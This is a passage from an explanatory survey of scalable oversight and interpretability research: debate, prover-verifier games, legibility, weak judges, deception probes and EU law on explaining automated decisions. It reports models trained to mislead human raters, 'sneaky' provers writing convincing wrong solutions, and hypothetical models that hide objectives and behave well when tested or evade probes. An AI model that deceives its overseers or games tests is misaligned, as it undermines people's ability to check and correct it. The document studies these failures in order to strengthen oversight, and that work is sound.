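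The model solved 93 of the 120 puzzles without programs and 68 with the best method that required them. Together, the program methods solved seven puzzles that the model failed without programs, and failed 28 that it solved without them. Requiring a checkable answer therefore lost at least 25 puzzles on this test, separate from any accuracy that models lose when developers train them to write more legibly.

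Some of the direct method's lead over the programs reflects how the researchers set up the comparison. The programs had to use a special vocabulary of 91 functions. When the model could also write ordinary Python, the number of puzzles that no program method solved fell from 28 to 21, and the number that only programs solved rose from seven to nine. The direct method also made more calls to the model, nearly 17 per puzzle. But its lead may not shrink as models improve. With a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, it grew to more than 30 puzzles.

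For 27 of the 28 puzzles that only the direct method solved, the model had produced a program that passed the check by reproducing every worked example but still failed on the new grid. Overall, 106 puzzles had at least one program that passed, but no method that required programs solved more than 68. Several rules fit the same examples, much as several explanations of a network can pass the same tests.

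Programs that failed an example almost never gave the right answer, so the check was good at ruling programs out. It was only fairly good at confirming them, because at least 36% of the puzzles with a passing program went unsolved. An observer would have done better to accept the model's unexplained answers, which solved 78% of the puzzles, than to rely on programs that had passed every test available to her.

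The programs did bring other savings. Because the rules allow two attempts, a method that writes programs can stop once it has two that pass and give different answers for the new grid. This saved 38% of the 16 model calls allowed and left the score unchanged. Stopping at the first passing program saved 73% of the calls but solved ten fewer puzzles. Mutating and recombining existing programs could also improve them without calling the model again. When this started from two programs, it solved about nine more puzzles.

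Checkable programs also helped the researchers find a fault in existing work on quantum error correction, where a program called a decoder works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. When they rewrote a published decoder in a small, readable vocabulary, they found a setting that the standard software package does not make available. Using that setting cut the failure rate of one component from 48% to 5% with almost no extra computation.

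Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did not try asking the model to answer first and then write a program to explain its answer. This might keep more of the direct method's accuracy, and a program that reproduced both the examples and the answer would be some evidence for the answer. But the model would be writing the explanation to fit a conclusion it had already reached, so the observer would have to judge whether the program captured the intended rule or was merely written to agree with the answer.

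## Whether people and weaker models can tell sound arguments from unsound ones

The guarantees for debate assume that the judge settles the last small claim correctly. Real judges are people or language models with limited time and knowledge, and a fluent argument may persuade them whether or not it is sound. Researchers measure how often this happens by showing judges arguments for answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

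### When an explanation improves a decision

Suppose an AI system advises a user that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. If she has only this advice, she has to accept it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the system also highlights the path, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this example to argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice.

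They compare the maze to problems in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. Deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match may take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. The maze explanation can only prove that a way out exists, because a highlighted path that crosses a wall doesn't show that there is none.

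Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the path would still save enough work to improve decisions. They expect no such benefit when the user must find the nearest of three exits and the system highlights only the path to the one it recommends. They think highlighting the shortest path to each exit would solve the problem. But the user could then compare only the three lengths she was given. She would still have to trust that no exit has a shorter path, so she might do better to rely on the system without verifying its answer.

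Their standard for success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Even an inaccurate system can help a person reach it. Suppose an image classifier is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Someone who gets 80% of images right alone can accept the classifier's correct answers and classify the rest herself, for a total accuracy of 82% (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%).

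Fok and Weld applied this standard to 29 published experiments and judged that the explanation let people verify the AI system's advice in five of them. In all five, the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not beat the better of the two. In the remaining three it did, but so did people who saw the advice and the system's confidence without an explanation.

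This perfect split is weaker evidence because the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, two of the experiments used written rationales to help people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld counted only the interactive version as allowing verification. A better test would have people rate the explanations before anyone knew the results.

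Most of the 24 unhelpful explanations showed which parts of the input had influenced the system. In Fok and Weld's example, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the system, but a user who reads only them will probably accept the wrong answer. Highlighting works much better for the question of where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source answers it.

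A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation. A user who notices the flaw may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters much less than verifiability for a single decision, so Claude's account of carrying the 1 would meet their standard. They don't extend this view to debugging a model, where people may need to know what it really did.

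Some advice, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, can't be verified when it is given. One recommendation for such cases is to rely on the person or system more likely to be right. If a person has been right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, she should accept the system's answer when she is unsure. An occasional error doesn't make that a bad policy.

Even when an explanation can be verified, some readers may be unable to verify it. Fok and Weld draw on work by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos on when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. The group must share a system of concepts and have enough information to solve the problem. The member with the answer must have the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct solution.

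### Persuasion without a check

People sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) described an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. Some people heard no reason. Others heard "because I'm in a rush" or "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for going first, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. The table shows how many agreed.

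| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, it worked no better than giving no reason, probably because people paid more attention when agreeing was more inconvenient. The experiment involved only 120 people, and it measured whether they would do a favour, not whether they believed a claim.

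*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with software. Thirty people used a program that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. Those who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones. The study is too small to show that the two have the same effect, but its result fits Fok and Weld's observation that explanations can raise trust regardless of their quality.

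A well-written but false explanation can do more harm than an empty one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge factual claims using either explanations from ChatGPT or passages from a search engine. People were about as accurate with either and worked faster with ChatGPT, but they relied on it too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than with search. People who read only ChatGPT's explanation had no passages to check the claim against, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and on how convincing the explanation sounded.

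Training can make this problem worse. Many developers train language models with human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. This kind of training did not make the model better at the tasks, but afterward people mistook its wrong answers for right ones about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and about 18 points more often on the programs.

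If people make more accurate decisions when an AI system explains its answers, that doesn't show they can tell good explanations from bad ones. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a system 90% of the time. If the explanations lead her to accept every answer, her accuracy rises to 90%, even if she can't recognise a single error. With a system that is right 60% of the time, accepting every answer lowers her accuracy to 60%. Fok and Weld found that studies in which explanations improved decisions often involved AI systems that were much more accurate than the people they advised, so blind trust could explain the improvement.

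### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

If people can't check a model's explanation, developers can try to train the model to write one that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They define legibility roughly as reasoning that is clear and easy to check.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. As training continued, people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to check the solution.

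Their remedy was a game between a large prover and a much smaller verifier, both from the GPT-4 family:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that score well with the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that score well.
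3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round with fresh copies of both models.

In the reward scheme that worked best, any solution that scored below the average for its problem received a fixed penalty, even if it suited the prover's role. For a solution that scored above the average, the reward was the difference between its score and the average if it suited the role, and the negative of that difference if it didn't. When the researchers put more weight on whether a solution was right or wrong, the two roles developed recognisably different styles, so the verifier could have learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

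Over several rounds, the sneaky solutions became more subtle. An early one rambled about why a boy might want to sell lemonade. A later one dealt with two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100. The correct result is 2.875, which means three gallons and $75 each. A careful reader can find the error by redoing the division, but the rest of the solution looks fine.

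Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to judge. They gave 75 raters 45 seconds per solution. The raters saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training and made 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of training, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more of its answers were correct.

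These raters saw every step, and most steps were arithmetic that they could redo if they had time. The results therefore suggest that the training made errors and correct steps easier to identify, though some raters may also have judged by style.

The evidence about solutions written to deceive people is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten raters saw solutions from each training round in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The raters' accuracy on the sneaky solutions was fairly high at first but fell as the model's training continued. A model trained this way can therefore learn to write both clear solutions and ones that mislead people, and users would need to be sure which role it is in.

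The verifier also has to be the right size relative to the prover. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used a ten-thousandth as much, the solutions filled up with phrases such as "let us introduce some useful notations". When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they hadn't tuned the training for every size.

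### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses by writing checkable solutions. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the loss in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment at about 20 percentage points. The legible model got 60% of problems right, while the model trained only for correctness got 80%.

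Much of this tax may arise because a language model works out its answer as it writes, so having to write for a weak reader may interfere with its thinking. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem without writing for a reader and another turn the solution into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver for accuracy and kept it fixed, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could judge them. They also trained a sneaky translator that argued for wrong answers. The table shows how many of 1,024 test problems each system got right.

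| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, partly because the translator earned its reward only if it kept the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it means only that the final answers match. The translator may justify an answer with steps the solver never took, so its text is a justification of the answer rather than an account of how the solver reached it.

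The comparison with the ordinary game also exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee point out that the single model had no space to reason before writing its proof, which might explain some of its poor result. Later translations were generally shorter and better organised, but misleading prose often has these qualities too, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

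The translator was supposed to keep the solver's answers, including the roughly 43% that were wrong. This is acceptable if the rewritten solution lets a reader see the mistake, but harmful if it makes the wrong answer more convincing. Kim and Lee prove that in their game's ideal outcome, the verifier accepts every translation with a correct answer and rejects every argument for a wrong one. The proof doesn't show that training will reach this outcome.

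### Using a stronger model's reasoning

A reader can benefit from an argument without being able to check it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured both abilities in small language models. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, from 12 openly available models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a law-school entrance exam.

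They cut each trace at many points, gave the part before each cut to a weaker model and asked it to finish the problem. The trace's transfer utility is the weaker model's average accuracy across the cuts. A trace scores well if it states useful steps early enough for a weaker model to continue from them.

The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the problems correctly but came 11th in transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first with an accuracy of 70%, and a model with 58% came second. More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful traces. One likely reason is that strong models skip steps that weaker ones need.

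A weak model could also succeed by copying an answer that appears early in the trace. To rule this out, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only beginnings that didn't yet contain the answer, and the ranking remained similar.

The researchers then tested checking directly by asking weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct. For half of this test, a larger model had inserted an error partway through a trace and carried it through to the conclusion. The other half used genuine mistakes on problems that most of the models got wrong. The weak models could work through the steps but had no reference material to consult.

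In mathematics, traces with high transfer utility were also easier to check. With inserted errors, the ranking by transfer utility closely matched the ranking by precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong), with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. With genuine mistakes, the correlation was 0.87. On the law-school questions, the weak models raised fewer false alarms on traces with higher transfer utility but didn't catch more errors. In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length.

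The science result makes sense if checking an argument requires facts that aren't in it. A weak model can redo a calculation, but it can't tell from the trace whether an enzyme behaves as described, and clearer writing won't give it that knowledge. The correlations cover only about a dozen models, so they don't show that training a model to write more useful traces would make its errors easier to catch.

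Genuine mistakes can be much harder to detect than errors inserted on purpose. Roytburg and colleagues measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of errors caught. On mathematical traces from GPT-OSS-120B, one weak model scored 0.83 with inserted errors but 0.47 with genuine mistakes. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.80. A monitor that performs well on inserted errors may therefore do much worse in practice.

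### When a model follows bad reasoning

*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) measured how often reasoning from one model changes another's answer. Four models wrote solutions, and seven others received them. If a receiver had got a question wrong alone, the researchers gave it a correct solution. If it had got the question right, they gave it a solution to which the author had deliberately added an error.

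| Questions | Wrong answers that sound reasoning corrected | Right answers that corrupted reasoning overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| Simple word problems | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| School science | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| Common sense | 74.0% | 29.9% |

The receivers could in principle have checked the arithmetic, but their prompt told them to use the logic provided. The table therefore shows how readily they followed reasoning when told to, and they might have caught more errors if told to look for them. The figures also depend on the solutions the receivers were sent. One author, DeepSeek-R1, often refused to corrupt its solution and sent a correct one, which lowered the overturn rates. In a sample of corrupted solutions, annotators judged about a quarter to be incoherent.

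One receiver, Gemma3-12B, answered only 50 of 757 four-choice science questions correctly without help. Random guessing would have gotten about 189 right, which suggests a problem with how the model answered or how the researchers recorded its answers. That problem may have inflated the correction rate for science, since any sound solution would seem to help.

Whether a receiver gains overall depends on how often it is right alone and how often the reasoning it gets is sound. The estimates here use the arithmetic rates and, for simplicity, ignore right answers that sound reasoning spoils and wrong answers that corrupted reasoning fixes. A receiver that is right half the time alone gains from following every solution if more than about 40% of them are sound. One that is right 90% of the time gains only if more than about 86% are sound, because it has fewer errors to correct and more right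 answers to lose.

Larger models weren't always harder to mislead. Llama3.1-70B is five times larger than Phi4-14B, but corrupted solutions overturned more of Llama's correct answers on all four kinds of question. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy alone doesn't show how it will respond to another model's reasoning.

### Adding a critic

In a debate, the judge hears from someone who may disagree with the argument. Early experiments with people had mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions under time pressure. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues reported that people judged correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The judges couldn't read the whole text, but the experts could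 show them verified quotations, so the judges had some evidence to check.

Debate may help in such cases mainly because the experts reveal evidence that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage by using language models as judges and showing them the whole problem and the proposed answer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the same test on which checkable programs were less accurate than direct answers.

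A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model then decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued. Neither model had to defend an answer it judged wrong, so the single advocate was at no artificial disadvantage. The judge then decided whether the proposed answer was correct.

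The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge could not score well by accepting everything. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

The table shows how much debate changed this score compared with a single advocate. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the answer for itself in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

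| Task | Debater, judge | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, single advocate | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

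The gain in the top row varies with the wording of the judge's instructions and shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

These judges had specific claims to check. On a grid puzzle, a critic might point out that the proposed rule fails on one of the worked examples, and the judge can apply the rule to that example. For a program, the critic might give an input that produces the wrong output. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers.

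Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved, and neither held for the other two. But a judge has little to gain from a critic that is no better than it is, whether or not it checks what the critic says, so the experiment can't show how much the checking contributed.

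When debate helped, the judges scored within three points of the critic, as they would have if they had simply copied its verdicts, so the scores leave some doubt about whether they checked its arguments. The review of transcripts suggests that they did. However, no critic in this experiment had an incentive to lie, and only a test with a critic that is confidently wrong or trying to deceive would show whether the judges' checks protect them.

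A single critique helped the judges, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so for this use a developer could leave out the rebuttals to save computation.

### Asking the experts to agree

The judge can check less when the question is graduate-level science. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that a weak judge shouldn't have to choose between two sophisticated arguments on a subject it doesn't understand. They instead have the experts try to resolve the disagreement themselves.

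Two stronger models start with different answers, at least one of them correct. After reading each other's arguments, they look for the crux, the premise or step behind their disagreement. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and the weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its position.

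On three sets of expert-level questions, judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time on average after these discussions and 49.2% of the time after debates. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would give 50%, and on average the debates did not help these judges choose.

The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the judges became better at recognising sound arguments. Jiang and colleagues describe the judge's accuracy roughly as

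accuracy ≈ P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × P(judge then chooses correctly).

Suppose the experts agree on the right answer in half of cases, agree on a wrong one in a quarter, and still disagree in the rest. A judge who accepts every agreement and otherwise tosses a coin will be right 62.5% of the time without understanding any of the arguments. The figures are invented, but the example shows that discussion between the experts can produce the whole gain.

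The judges had only the questions and the arguments to work from. When the experts narrowed the dispute to a calculation, a judge might have been able to redo it. When the experts agreed, the judge had to rely mostly on their agreement. Jiang and colleagues build this into their theory by assuming that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both experts agree.

This is reasonable if the experts are honest and well calibrated, and Jiang and colleagues say they assume broadly reliable experts. But two experts who share a misconception, or who both want to mislead the judge, would agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would accept it. A debate at least gives one side a reason to keep objecting.

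### When nobody knows the answer

All of these experiments relied on questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed the answers to decide which solutions to reward, and Kim and Lee gave the answers to the sneaky translator. Elasky and colleagues could score a judge only because a program or an answer key could check each answer. People are most likely to want help from a stronger model on questions that have no answer key.

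The results may carry over to those questions, but there is little evidence so far that they do. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single collection of grade-school problems and tested no other subjects. Roytburg and colleagues compared subjects and found that the link between useful reasoning and reliable checking was weaker in law-school logic than in mathematics and absent in science. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but haven't tested this.

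Kirchner and colleagues suggest that when correct answers are unavailable, training could use other signals, such as whether a model's answers are consistent or how convincing its arguments are. Their own experiments show that relying on the second signal is risky. When they rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, fewer than one in five of its answers were correct at the end of early training rounds.

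## Which uses of interpretability need an explanation the user can check

How much a weak judge matters depends on what the explanation is for. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) lists several things a user may want to do with a model, such as learn from it, control it, predict its output, verify its decisions or track down a fault. Each use requires somebody to check something, but not always the explanation, and the person who checks is not always the person who receives the explanation.

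### Debugging

A developer who wants to fix a fault can often test whether the repair works. For example, an early version of Claude answered English messages in Russian, and researchers blamed half-translated training examples. If correcting those examples and retraining removes the fault, the developer has what she wanted, even if she is wrong about how the examples caused it.

Rarer faults take more testing. As with a source's clean record, she needs about 300 clean conversations to be 95% confident that she has repaired a fault that affected one conversation in 100, and about 30,000 if it affected one in 10,000.

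A successful repair is weaker evidence for the explanation that suggested it, because retraining changes many things at once and the fault might have gone away anyway. The developer could test this by removing the same number of randomly chosen examples instead, retraining, and checking whether the fault remains. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar control for interpretability methods in general, such as running them on a network with shuffled weights, where they should find nothing.

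Repairs are a poor check when the model may have learned to hide the fault. Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate in 2018, warns in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that penalising bad behaviour in training could produce models that simply try harder to avoid the penalty. The behaviour would then disappear from the developer's tests even if she had not fixed its cause.

### Assurance against hidden properties

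Laws and policies adopted since 2019 increasingly call for evidence that an AI model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Developers mostly respond with behavioural tests, including red-teaming, which deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such tests cannot support these claims, however well people carry them out. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

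Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if what the test measured doesn't support what the developer asserts. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept behavioural tests for bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has a capability, since a model that performs a task in a test can perform it. They object only to using the tests to show that something is absent.

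Seth and Sankarapu compared the model access needed to produce the evidence required by 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks with the access outside evaluators usually get. The two did not fully match in any of their seven main cases. California's SB-53 was rated worst of the seven. It kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier, vetoed bill but dropped that bill's requirement for a third-party safety assessment. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

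The central argument holds strictly only for a model that hides its objective in every test. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden objective, and that some share of these recognise every test and behave well. The others have a 50% chance of failing each test, independently of the rest, and models without a hidden objective always pass. The table shows the chance that a model has a hidden objective after it passes several tests in a row.

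| Share of hidden-objective models that always behave in tests | 1 clean test | 5 clean tests | 20 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| A tenth | 5.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Half | 7.7% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Seth and Sankarapu's argument describes the bottom row. In the middle rows, testing helps at first and then stops helping. The remaining chance of a hidden objective depends on a share that nobody knows, but that is probably not zero, since models show signs of recognising tests. Behavioural tests can therefore be evidence against a hidden objective, but running more of them cannot reduce the risk below a certain level, and even 1% may be far too high for a catastrophic risk.

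One objection is that regulators certify aircraft and medicines largely by testing them. Seth and Sankarapu reply that people understand fairly well how these fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. A simpler difference is that an AI model, unlike a wing, might behave better because someone is testing it.

They want outside evaluators to examine the inside of the model as well, at first under voluntary agreements. In their proposed pilot, the developer makes a specific claim, for example that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, and supplies three kinds of evidence:

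- a probe, which predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal;
- a patching experiment, which identifies components that the model needs in order to refuse;
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training and not before.

The evaluator reproduces all three on protected hardware that keeps the model's parameters secret. She sets minimum scores in advance, works within a fixed limit on computing, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and publishes the outcome even if the evidence fails. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of evidence is not yet feasible for the largest models.

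In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. But if an evaluator used such a probe on 10,000 answers, ten of them deceptive, it would flag about ten answers correctly and 100 wrongly, so someone would still have to work out which flagged answers were deceptive.

But the argument against behavioural tests applies to probes too. Researchers build a probe from known examples of deception. If a model represents its own deception differently from those examples, the probe may find nothing, just as it would in an honest model. The table above would then hold for probes, with "always behave in tests" replaced by "always escape the probe". Probes do better only if escaping a probe is harder for a model than behaving well in a test. That is plausible, but the studies used deception that researchers had set up.

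Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to produce the signal the probe is built to detect, and they hope that requiring three kinds of evidence will make this harder. It will if the three fail for different reasons. But they may not, because the developer supplies all three, and all three test for the same property, which she defined.

A more basic limitation is that the pilot also accepts only claims that an evaluator can settle using her own test set. That includes "the model refuses these requests" but not "the model has no hidden objective". The pilot would therefore give better evidence for claims that behavioural tests can already partly support, and leave out the claims that prompted the proposal. Seth and Sankarapu do say that if evaluators cannot reproduce the internal evidence, governments should ask developers to prove less. They would also revise their position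 if ordinary tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release.

Another option is to limit the harm a deployed model could do even if it had a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this addresses a different question, because the laws often concern the model itself. But a regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm might accept such controls, and would then have to check those instead of an explanation of the model.

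### Contesting a decision

When someone disputes an automated decision, the observer is the person the decision affects, who usually has little time and no access to the system. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading EU ruling on what explanation they may demand.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that she was not creditworthy. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to explain its assessment.

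A Vienna court then had to decide what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive her own data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could verify this, the expert also wanted her to receive a list of other people's scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the list included those people's data, CK could search it for the kind of contradiction that exposes a dishonest bouncer.

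The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can check whether it is accurate. It feared that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could give incorrect information.

The Court of Justice held that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the standard as letting her understand which of her data the company used and how.

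CK therefore has a right to a true explanation that she can read, but the ruling doesn't say that she must be able to check it. She has a separate right to confirm that her personal data are correct. The explanation still differs in practice from a bare assertion, because the law requires it to describe what the company actually did. A false explanation breaks the law, and a company that lies could be caught if someone with more access looks.

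A regulator could do the checking. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Vienna court also asked whether the authority could test the explanation for accuracy, but the Court of Justice answered only that the authority or court must balance the competing rights. Still, the law already lets data protection authorities obtain any information they need for their work, so they could test the explanation if they wanted to.

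Suppose the agency tells CK that an income €200 a month higher would have been enough. She could check this by resubmitting her data once with the higher income, but only if the agency let her. Even if the statement is true, her address or sex could also have counted against her.

The legal commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions. The ruling secures explanations they can understand, but it excludes detailed technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure, which makes independent assessment harder. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, asks how the ruling fits with the separate right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

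### Explanations that fit their user

The Court of Justice rejected the bare formula because of who would have to read it. Barbiero and colleagues make the reader's limits part of the definition of interpretability. Their "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding how far each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. Such a user might judge an object to be 0.9 round and 0.3 small, and so 0.27 "small and round" if she multiplies the two. A model is interpretable for her under three conditions:

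- It uses her words as she does.
- Its output depends only on the concepts those words name.
- It combines them only in ways she can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly well defined, but no person could make sense of it.

The user can test some of this herself. If she enlarges an apple in a picture, the model's score for size should go up. If the model says that the object is an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference. A few such tests can't cover every input, so Barbiero and colleagues also describe ways to design a network that must always meet the conditions. The user would then have to trust whoever verified the design, but one verification would be enough for everyone who used the model.

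These conditions apply to the model itself. If the model is a short rule over concepts the user understands, she can work out the answer herself and compare it with the model's. If the rule is only a summary of an opaque network, she can follow it and still not know whether it matches what the network does, as with the 10-feature explanation that takes 10¹⁵ trials to check.

Barbiero and colleagues dispute that models simple enough for people to understand would perform badly. They report that language models built on their principles performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. If other researchers confirm the result on large models, it would weaken the case for settling for explanations that users can't check.

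### One audience for the claim and another for the evidence

Patients take medicines without being able to check how they work. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, use this to argue that the claim in an explanation and the evidence for it can be given to different people. In their example, a patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, and a pharmacologist can examine the clinical trials and physiological measurements that support it, without simplifying them.

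They apply the same structure to models. A claim might be that one part of a model makes risk lowest at age 50 and higher on either side. The evidence is that this part computes

f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ greater than 0.

The slope, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at 50, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so 50 is the minimum. A patient who doesn't know calculus could still do a small check if she can run this part of the model on its own. She can enter ages 30, 50 and 70 and see whether 30 and 70 give the same value and 50 gives a lower one.

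Several experts can also each check one part of the evidence, but someone has to check how the parts combine. If one part gives a factor of 2 for age and another gives 3 for blood pressure, the model might add them to get 5 or multiply them to get 6. Merry and colleagues therefore count a model as fully explained only when every part and every combination of parts has its own claim and evidence. They add that such an explanation can be complete and correct even if the model is wrong about the world, because the evidence concerns only what the model does.

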